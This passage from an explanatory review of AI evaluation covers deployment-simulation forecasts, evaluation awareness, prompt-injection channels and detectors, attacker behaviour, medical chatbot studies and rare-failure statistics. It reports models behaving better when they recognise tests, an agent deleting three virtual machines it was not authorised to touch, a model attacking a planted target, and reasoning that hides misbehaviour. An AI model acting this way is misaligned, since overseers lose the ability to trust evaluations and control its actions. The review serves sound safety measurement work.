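much closer to the 63.4 observed than the raw 36.5 was. But the adjustment doesn't always help. For non-violent wrongdoing it turns a nearly perfect forecast of 12.0 into 8.0, when the observed rate was 11.4. It works only if the simulator distorts both models equally.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would raise the share of replies with disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and lower the share with bad responses on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI singled out these changes using a 10% significance threshold, without correcting for the number of faults tested. Testing ten faults at that threshold would produce one false finding on average if none of them had really changed.

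The fifth step, checking the forecast, has been hard to sustain. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulator so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with what happened.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better when it classifies a prompt as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of the prompts it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of a benchmark's prompts as tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it misbehaves on about 0.12% of benchmark prompts and 1.9% of real requests. A test cue is like the date stamp in the earlier camera example, except that the model reacts to it.

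Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each finished conversation as real traffic or an evaluation. Two monitors checked the model's written reasoning, one for statements that it was in a test of its alignment and the other for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

| Source of conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
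|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of coding or question answering | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector recognised nearly every traditional test, whether public or private. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious signs in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

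These figures are strong evidence that replayed conversations look more natural than invented ones. They don't show that a model could never tell a replay from real traffic. The detector judged each conversation separately and was given only two options, real traffic or an evaluation. Spotting a test when asked also differs from thinking about it unprompted, which happened much less often. The monitors come closer to measuring unprompted suspicion, but they can only catch what the model writes down.

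### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are much harder to replay than chat. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, code repositories and network services, and testers usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state. They also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage they want to forecast.

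Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the response to each tool call. They gave this tool simulator several aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call can get an identical result, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services.

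They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 continued each session in the simulator. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then given the real and simulated endings and had to pick the real one. This resembles the classifier test, and a perfect imitation would score 50%. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them.

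The score depends on the judge as well as the simulator, and the team had tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds. When OpenAI later tested replays of GPT-5.6 Sol with that same model as the judge, the judge chose the simulated ending 42% of the time. A realistic ending doesn't guarantee a realistic fault rate, but when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the fault rates were close to those in real use.

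OpenAI has used the coding version for at least two later models. It forecast that severe misbehaviour would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, where "severe" means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others and ran the clean-up on those. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's sessions alone.

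By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on 54,218 tasks from inside the company, the monitor flagged fewer severe actions by GPT-6 Astra (34) than by GPT-5.6 Sol (73). If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

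Those results also show that replay doesn't permanently remove evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. A mix of models produced the original sessions, so the 0.76% isn't directly comparable. But Astra and Sol continued the same tasks with the same kind of tool simulator, and Astra's reasoning showed this awareness more than three times as often.

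When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. OpenAI also gives more weight to the head-to-head comparison, in which Astra's simulated endings passed as real 42.6% of the time, and it found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated sessions. However, leaving out suspicious cases only works when the model voices its suspicion, and the same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra probably does behave better in simulated coding work, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

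### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private logs, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection of conversations that the LENS study used. There was good reason to doubt this would work, because the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots differently, and the users had all agreed to publication, so they may have left out sensitive matters.

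Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The fault rates estimated from these replies differed from the real rates by a mean of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for estimates from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The estimates are accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but not to settle a close comparison between two models.

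*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider analysis than the paper's, adding GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and covering 19 kinds of fault, so its figures differ. For instance, hiding a model's full reasoning from the grader, as it is usually hidden from outsiders, raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold with five models, and from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold with the paper's three. Across the five models, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

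WildChat did much worse on six faults that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, such as lying about tools or promising to carry on in the background. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the others. This is hard to reconcile with the mean error of 3.6-fold for misaligned behaviour in general, so the two figures were probably averaged differently. The likely reason for the larger errors is that many of the sampled conversations are short. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Even so, calculator hacking, one of the six, appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a rate similar to the real one.

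A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four laboratories and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

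This agreement is hard to interpret. WildChat may pick up a tendency that also shows in high-stakes situations. Or, in Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious reading, both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. There were no real fault rates to check against for the other companies' models, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

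### What the replay leaves out

In the main study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, requests from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. If people ask for different things in temporary chats, the forecasts don't reflect that.

Each replay also covers only one reply. The earlier replies came from the old model, and the conversation might have gone differently with the new one. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, so this may matter little for the faults in the study. It could matter more for faults that may build up over a long exchange, such as encouraging a user to depend on the model. GPT-5.4's real rate for that fault was 32.1 per 100,000, about three times the forecast of 10.6,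 though the study doesn't establish that replaying single replies caused the gap.

The check after release tests the simulation but doesn't correct for the automatic grader's own mistakes, because the same grader is used both times. If a grader misses half of all cases of a fault and finds 10 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, the forecast looks perfect, but the true rate is 20 per 100,000. OpenAI had validated its graders beforehand, but it acknowledges that the one for invented facts raises many false alarms. Several graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss more faults if models learned to hide their intentions.

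Old conversations can't contain requests that only make sense with a new ability or tool, and a sample of any practical size will miss very rare faults. OpenAI's internal replays use employees' ordinary coding tasks. But the most serious misbehaviour that the Astra system card mentions, earlier models' part in a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, arose from attempts at very difficult problems in a hacking benchmark. OpenAI built a separate test from such problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts, while its rate of severe flags on the ordinary coding tasks was 0.135%.

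## When attackers and users respond to the system

Replaying old conversations through a new model gives a good forecast only if people send the new model similar requests. But some people change what they send in response to the model's behavior. Spammers reword their messages once a filter starts to block them, and patients tell a chatbot more or less about their symptoms depending on what it asks. The deployment distribution $Q$ then depends on the model, so it doesn't exist before release and testers can't draw cases from it.

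### A distribution that depends on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, build this dependence into the definition of risk. Write $Q(f)$ for the distribution of inputs and answers that results from using model $f$. The risk in deployment, which they call the performative risk, is

$$R_{Q(f)}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q(f)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

While an older model $g$ is still in use, testers can collect data only from $Q(g)$, so they measure $R_{Q(g)}(f)$ rather than $R_{Q(f)}(f)$. A silent run of $f$ has the same limit, because nobody can respond to predictions they don't see.

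The model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. In a hypothetical group, 6% of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk would add 0.4 percentage points to the actual default rate.

- **Round one:** The bank trains a model on loans made at the lowest rate. It predicts 6%, which is exactly right for those loans. In use, the prediction raises the interest rate, and $6 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4\%$ of borrowers default.
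- **Round two:** The bank retrains on the new loans, and the model predicts 8.4%. Interest rises again, and $6 + 0.4 \times 8.4 = 9.36\%$ default.

Both models fit their test data perfectly, but both underestimated risk in use. Further rounds of retraining bring the prediction closer to 10%, where it matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the model doesn't change the data too much. For the loan example with squared error, this requires each additional percentage point of predicted risk to add less than one percentage point of actual risk.

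If people react abruptly to a model's predictions, retraining may never produce a stable model. For example, a traffic app might predict a jam, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. After retraining on data from the clear road, the app predicts no jam, and the drivers come back.

A stable model can also be bad. When the bank predicts a 10% risk, four in ten defaults happen only because of the prediction. A model that predicted no risk for anyone would have a lower average squared error (0.06 instead of 0.09), since interest would stay low and fewer people would default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model arrive at the model with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for continually updating a model will reach stability,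 so a developer learns little about a model's risk from finding that retraining no longer changes it.

This theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. That is plausible for borrowers facing an interest rate, but less so for attackers, who can learn from each attempt.

### Worst-case tests and what attackers do

The usual attack test for a classifier doesn't try to predict what attackers will send. It looks for the most damaging small change to each benchmark input:

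$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the changed input, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, such as the most any pixel's brightness may change. Testers often use gradients to search for $x'$. Gradients show how the loss responds to a slight change in each part of the input, and computing them directly requires access to the model's internals.

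A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, but the numerical limit covers only what the attacker can change. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that the attacks researchers study differ from the ones that occur, because real attackers choose the easiest method that works. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been unsure about. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

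Deployed systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers block attackers who send many trial messages, and delayed verdicts give attackers little feedback. Research papers usually measure how much effort an attack takes by counting its queries to the model, which leaves out human work. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winner last.

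The evidence about real attackers may miss successful attacks. An attack that worked well could leave the detector confidently wrong, and such a page would not be among the 9,000 uncertain ones. The incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no independent evidence.

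Worst-case tests are also useful regardless of how attackers behave today. A classifier can be right on 98% of ordinary images and wrong on nearly all of them after a change too small to see, which an average over ordinary data would not reveal. If the search finds the worst change within the test's limit, the result holds for every attacker who stays within that limit, however they respond to the model. An average over past attacks doesn't provide this assurance. But the result doesn't cover attackers who go far beyond the limit, such as someone who builds a new phishing page from scratch. A weak search can also miss the worst change and make the model look safer than it is.

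### When a hardened model is worth its cost

Developers can train a model to resist such attacks, but it usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), work out when the trade is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening the model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

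$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-A)+p}_{\text{ordinary model}}=\underbrace{1-A+z}_{\text{hardened model}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=pA.$$

If an undefended model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This threshold leaves out the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times as much for the hardened model.

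The result depends heavily on how much damage each kind of error does. By the same calculation, if a successful attack does ten times the damage of an ordinary error, the hardened model can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't cooperate in recovering it. The attack rate $p$ can also change, because a model that is easy to fool gives attackers a reason to come back. A rate measured before they discover the weakness will therefore be too low. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, which gives a statistical upper bound on $p$ and, if repeated, would show it rising.

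Raff and colleagues conclude from their case studies that hardened models are most useful in two situations: after a security breach has exposed the model or its data, and when a company ships the model to users who can take it apart, as antivirus makers do. In other situations they prefer cheaper measures, such as restricting who can query the model. They rate the likelihood of each kind of attack partly on their own judgement, but distinguishing these situations is useful. Open-weight language models belong to the second group, because anyone can download and study them. Raff and colleagues also value laboratory attacks as a way to learn what models can and can't do.

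### Attacks through more than one input channel

An AI agent reads material from several sources, and an attacker may be able to plant instructions in more than one of them. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on four groups of tasks, sending identical malicious text through either of two input channels. On the channel that benchmarks usually test, the attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. The average rose to 46.5% when calculated using whichever channel had the higher success rate for each model and group of tasks.

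The higher figure is more relevant for a determined attacker, who chooses the channel. It is probably somewhat too high, though, because some of the rates come from only 25 attempts, and picking the larger of two noisy rates tends to give an overestimate. Sakib and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, identifying each model's weaker channel from three groups of tasks and then measuring attacks through it on the fourth. The average was 44.0%, but the 95% interval for the increase over 37.5% runs from −1.5 to 18.2 percentage points.

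The average also hides how much the effect varied between models. The median model's success rate was only 1.4 points higher on its worse channel, and without the two most affected models the average increase was 2.1 points. One model's rate rose from 8.8% on the usual channel to 74.6% on the other, while another's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Changing the channel reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, so a company that used a single-channel benchmark to choose the safer of two models could easily have chosen the wrong one.

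In a smaller test with three models, the effect of one defence also depended on the channel. It cut the attack success rate on the usual channel from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate on the other channel was 54.6% with the defence and 51.1% without it. Another defence stopped every attack on both channels, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

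Many systems place a detector in front of the language model to block malicious prompts. The detector can miss an attack or block a harmless request, and a change in the inputs can affect one error without the other. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors on familiar and shifted text. These are the results for two of them on 250 attacks and 250 harmless inputs from each field:

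| Detector | Field | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small neural network | Code | 43.5% | 2.9% |
| DistilBERT | Legal text | 99.2% | 25.4% |
| Word-frequency model | Code | 91.6% | 0.4% |
| Word-frequency model | Legal text | 96.8% | 25.2% |

DistilBERT's false alarm rate on legal text varied widely between training runs, so the 25.4% figure is imprecise. Even so, an operator would need a different remedy in each field, and a single combined score wouldn't show which one to use.

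The most accurate detector on familiar data, a larger neural network called DeBERTa, blocked only 1.2% of harmless prompts there. On harmless prompts from public datasets that mentioned topics such as security or system instructions, it blocked 31%. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult and warn against reading the figure as a deployment rate. The rate at a particular site depends on the mix, as it did for the camera. If such prompts make up 2% of a shop's harmless messages, the detector would block about 1.8% of harmless messages overall. At a security company where they make up half, it would block about 16%. (Both figures assume that the site's messages resemble the test prompts.)

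The benchmark's figures for missed attacks may not hold in deployment, because its attackers get no feedback from the detector and never adapt. Real attackers who discovered that DistilBERT misses more than half of the attacks in code could concentrate on code, and its overall detection rate would then fall towards 43.5%, its rate for those attacks. Knowing the present mix of attacks wouldn't be enough to predict this. Kaur found that benchmark attack prompts also differ greatly from ordinary traffic, so they can't show the mix of harmless requests either.

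### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

Ordinary users also respond to the system, even though they aren't trying to defeat it. In a conversation, everything the user writes after the first message depends partly on the model's replies. A test that supplies a complete question and scores a single answer doesn't capture this dependence.

Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in a preregistered randomised study with 1,298 members of the public, which *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes. When given the medical scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who described the problem to the same models in their own words identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that had not been assigned a model.

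Poor descriptions of symptoms were only part of the problem. The models often mentioned the right condition, but they failed to ask for a missing detail, or the person left the condition out of their final decision. The loss in this study is therefore in the accuracy of people's conclusions, whereas the 94.9% describes what the models wrote. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* proposes evaluating AI systems by utility, meaning how much using the system changes a person's ability to reach a goal. By that measure, the models gave these users no detectable benefit, even though they were almost always right on their own.

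Simulated users would be a cheaper way to test conversations, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people. Two later studies of customer-service tasks suggest why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real participants with 31 language models playing the user. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely ambiguous or frustrated, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A tester therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount.

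The three models in the medical study date from 2024, and current models may be much better at asking questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six newer models judged the urgency of 60 written medical cases. Accuracy was 81.8% with exam-style prompts. When the same facts were written in a patient's style, accuracy was 78.7% if the models answered freely and 84.4% if they had to answer with a single letter, so the patient's wording in itself did not lower the score. But the patient-style messages kept every fact, and real patients leave things out.

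The scoring also affected the results. On the four clearest emergencies, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of exam-style answers and 50% of free answers. In every one of those free answers the model had advised care the same day, which the graders placed in the category "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many free answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care if a particular sign was present, and a test with only one turn can't score what happens next. (Exam-style prompts have the further drawback that a model may recognise them as a test.)

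Evidence on missing facts is less reassuring. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models were highly accurate when given a complete history. When the history was cut to 20%, the share of cases in which a model identified it as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. These patients were also simulated, so the figures may not apply to real ones.

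Professional users don't reliably catch a model's mistakes either. In a study at sixteen primary-care clinics in Kenya, which Sivanathan and colleagues also describe, a language model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of consultations included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those consultations, or about 4.6% of the total. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. The more errors clinicians catch, the more the model's own error rate overstates the risk to patients, and only observing the clinicians can show how many they catch.

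None of these later studies repeats the randomised comparison with current models, so the size of the gap between models alone and members of the public using them is now unknown. Such trials are rare. A review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that the evidence on symptom assessment consists mainly of people's own reports. Experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice mostly recorded what participants said they intended to do.

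## Rare failures and the size of the test

Even a test that draws its inputs from exactly the right source can miss a rare failure. This matters most for harms that should almost never happen, such as a fatal crash or usable instructions for making a weapon. Tests for these harms often find no failures, and the tester then has to work out which failure rates that result rules out.

### The rule of three

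Let $\theta$ be the chance of failure on each case. If the cases are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\theta$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-\theta) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-\theta) \approx -\theta$ for small $\theta$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Kaur gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. The largest of the eight test suites in the same audit has 2,100 prompts, and a clean run on it gives an upper bound of 0.14%.

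This bound applies to the benchmark risk $R_P$. Extending it to deployment requires a limit on the data gap. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be how common each kind of input is in the test and in deployment, and let $r(x)$ be the model's failure rate on that kind, assumed to be the same in both. If no kind is more than $w$ times commoner in deployment than in the test, then

$$R_Q=\sum_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,r(x)\;\le\; w\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)=w\,R_P.$$

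The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the weight from importance weighting, and $w$ is its largest value. With 3,000 clean cases and $w = 20$, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 2%. A tester would get the same bound from 150 clean cases drawn from deployment. This worst case occurs if the model fails only on the kinds of input that the test underrepresents most. If failures are spread evenly over all kinds of input, the deployment risk equals the benchmark risk.

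For a kind of input that the test never included, the ratio is infinite and this bound is uninformative. If a known share $u$ of deployment inputs is of such kinds, the bound becomes $wR_P + u$, so if 1% of inputs were of untested kinds, the bound would rise from 2% to 3%. $w$ can be infinite even when the statistical distance is small, as it was for the site where 4% of images showed fog and half the distance was only 0.04. $w$ is also hard to estimate because it depends on the most underrepresented kind of input, which has few test cases.

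### One fault in 10 million conversations

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and its developer tests it on 1 million conversations drawn from real use. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%.$$

A 95% chance of producing the fault would take about 30 million conversations. The developer also has to notice the fault. If the automatic grader misses half of all cases, the 9.5% chance falls to about 4.9%.

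This limits even the largest realistic tests. Deployment Simulation, by Williams and colleagues, analysed about 1.3 million conversations and registered a threshold of about 3 in 100,000 for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour, which is 300 times the rate in this example. But a service that handles a billion conversations would produce the one-in-10-million fault about 100 times.

### Driving to a fatality rate

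Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars, treating each mile as a case. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, it would have to cover

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. More ambitious goals take much longer. Measuring a rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than people, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

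Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance required by the 2016 calculation. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the target. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its published data and says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Its figures imply about 3 fatal or serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

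Combining miles across companies gives a larger total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) scales up Waymo's mileage according to its market share to estimate that the industry had driven about 300 million autonomous miles by December 2025. But a clean combined record for several different systems wouldn't establish the safety of any one of them.

A similar objection applies to a single company's data over time. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the calculation assumes the system and its pattern of use stay the same. Waymo pools every software release in its main comparison, arguing that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for statistics. But Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, says in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*,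 that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. Both are right, and statistics cannot resolve the conflict, because if every update might change the fatality rate, only the miles since the last update count as direct evidence.

The same article describes a failure on a kind of input with little data. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and six days later the state barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because it has few freeway miles so far. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets therefore can't give a useful upper limit on how often the cars mishandle a closed freeway lane.

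More common failures are much easier to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, the robotaxis had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. This is good evidence about crashes in general, but it applies to deaths only if the cars avoid fatal crashes as well as they avoid ordinary ones.

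### The evidential ceiling

An upper bound says which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. Kaur asks how far the same result should shift someone's belief between two particular rates, a worrying one $\theta_1$ and an acceptable one $\theta_0$. A clean run of $n$ independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0}\right)^{n}.$$

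With 520 prompts, $\theta_1 = 0.1\%$ and $\theta_0 = 0.05\%$, the factor is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of about 44% after a clean run. The evidence is weak because both rates are well under the rule-of-three bound of 0.57%, so a clean run is likely either way. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

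With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by 0.07, lowering a probability of 50% to about 7%. Even one harmful answer in 520 would favour the safer hypothesis, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because they can give strong evidence about common failures.

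The number of clean prompts needed grows in proportion as the failure becomes rarer:

| Rates compared | To halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right column depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the last column.

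Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget. If the largest feasible test has 100,000 prompts and the acceptable rate is half the worrying one, a clean result can't halve the odds of the worrying rate once that rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

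The mathematics is sound, but the test size of 100,000 is an assumption, and automatic grading has made much larger tests possible. With the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed, the limit would be about 1.1 in a million. The one-in-10-million fault would still fall below that limit. Kaur also doesn't claim that any particular harm is rarer than the limit, because nobody has good estimates of how often models would help with, say, a biological weapon.

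### When the cases aren't independent

Both the rule of three and the evidential ceiling assume independent cases. Benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

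Kaur calls this correction a rough guide for rare events and recommends modelling the correlation directly. The beta-binomial, a standard model for this, raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.2%. If every family passed or failed as a unit, the test would contain only about 21 independent cases, and the bound would be 13%. In that case, adding more paraphrases of the same requests would improve only the apparent precision.

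Published results often leave out what a reader would need to make this correction. According to Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't give how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate that the rate per prompt is between about 0.3% and 3.1%, but they can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience. In nine safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials, and none that described how the trials depended on one another.

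Data from self-driving cars has the same problem. Three Waymo vehicles entered the same closure on the same day, and counting them as three independent failures would exaggerate the evidence. Similarly, a thousand safe trips past one well-marked roadworks site provide little evidence of how the cars will handle the next site.

Evaluation awareness is a more serious case. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its good behaviour on every prompt has the same cause, and running a million more prompts that it recognises as tests would mostly confirm that it behaves well when tested.

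### Oversampling the risky cases

Testers can use stratified sampling to reduce the sample they need. They draw more cases from the groups most likely to fail, then weight each group's result by its real share of deployment, as in active testing.

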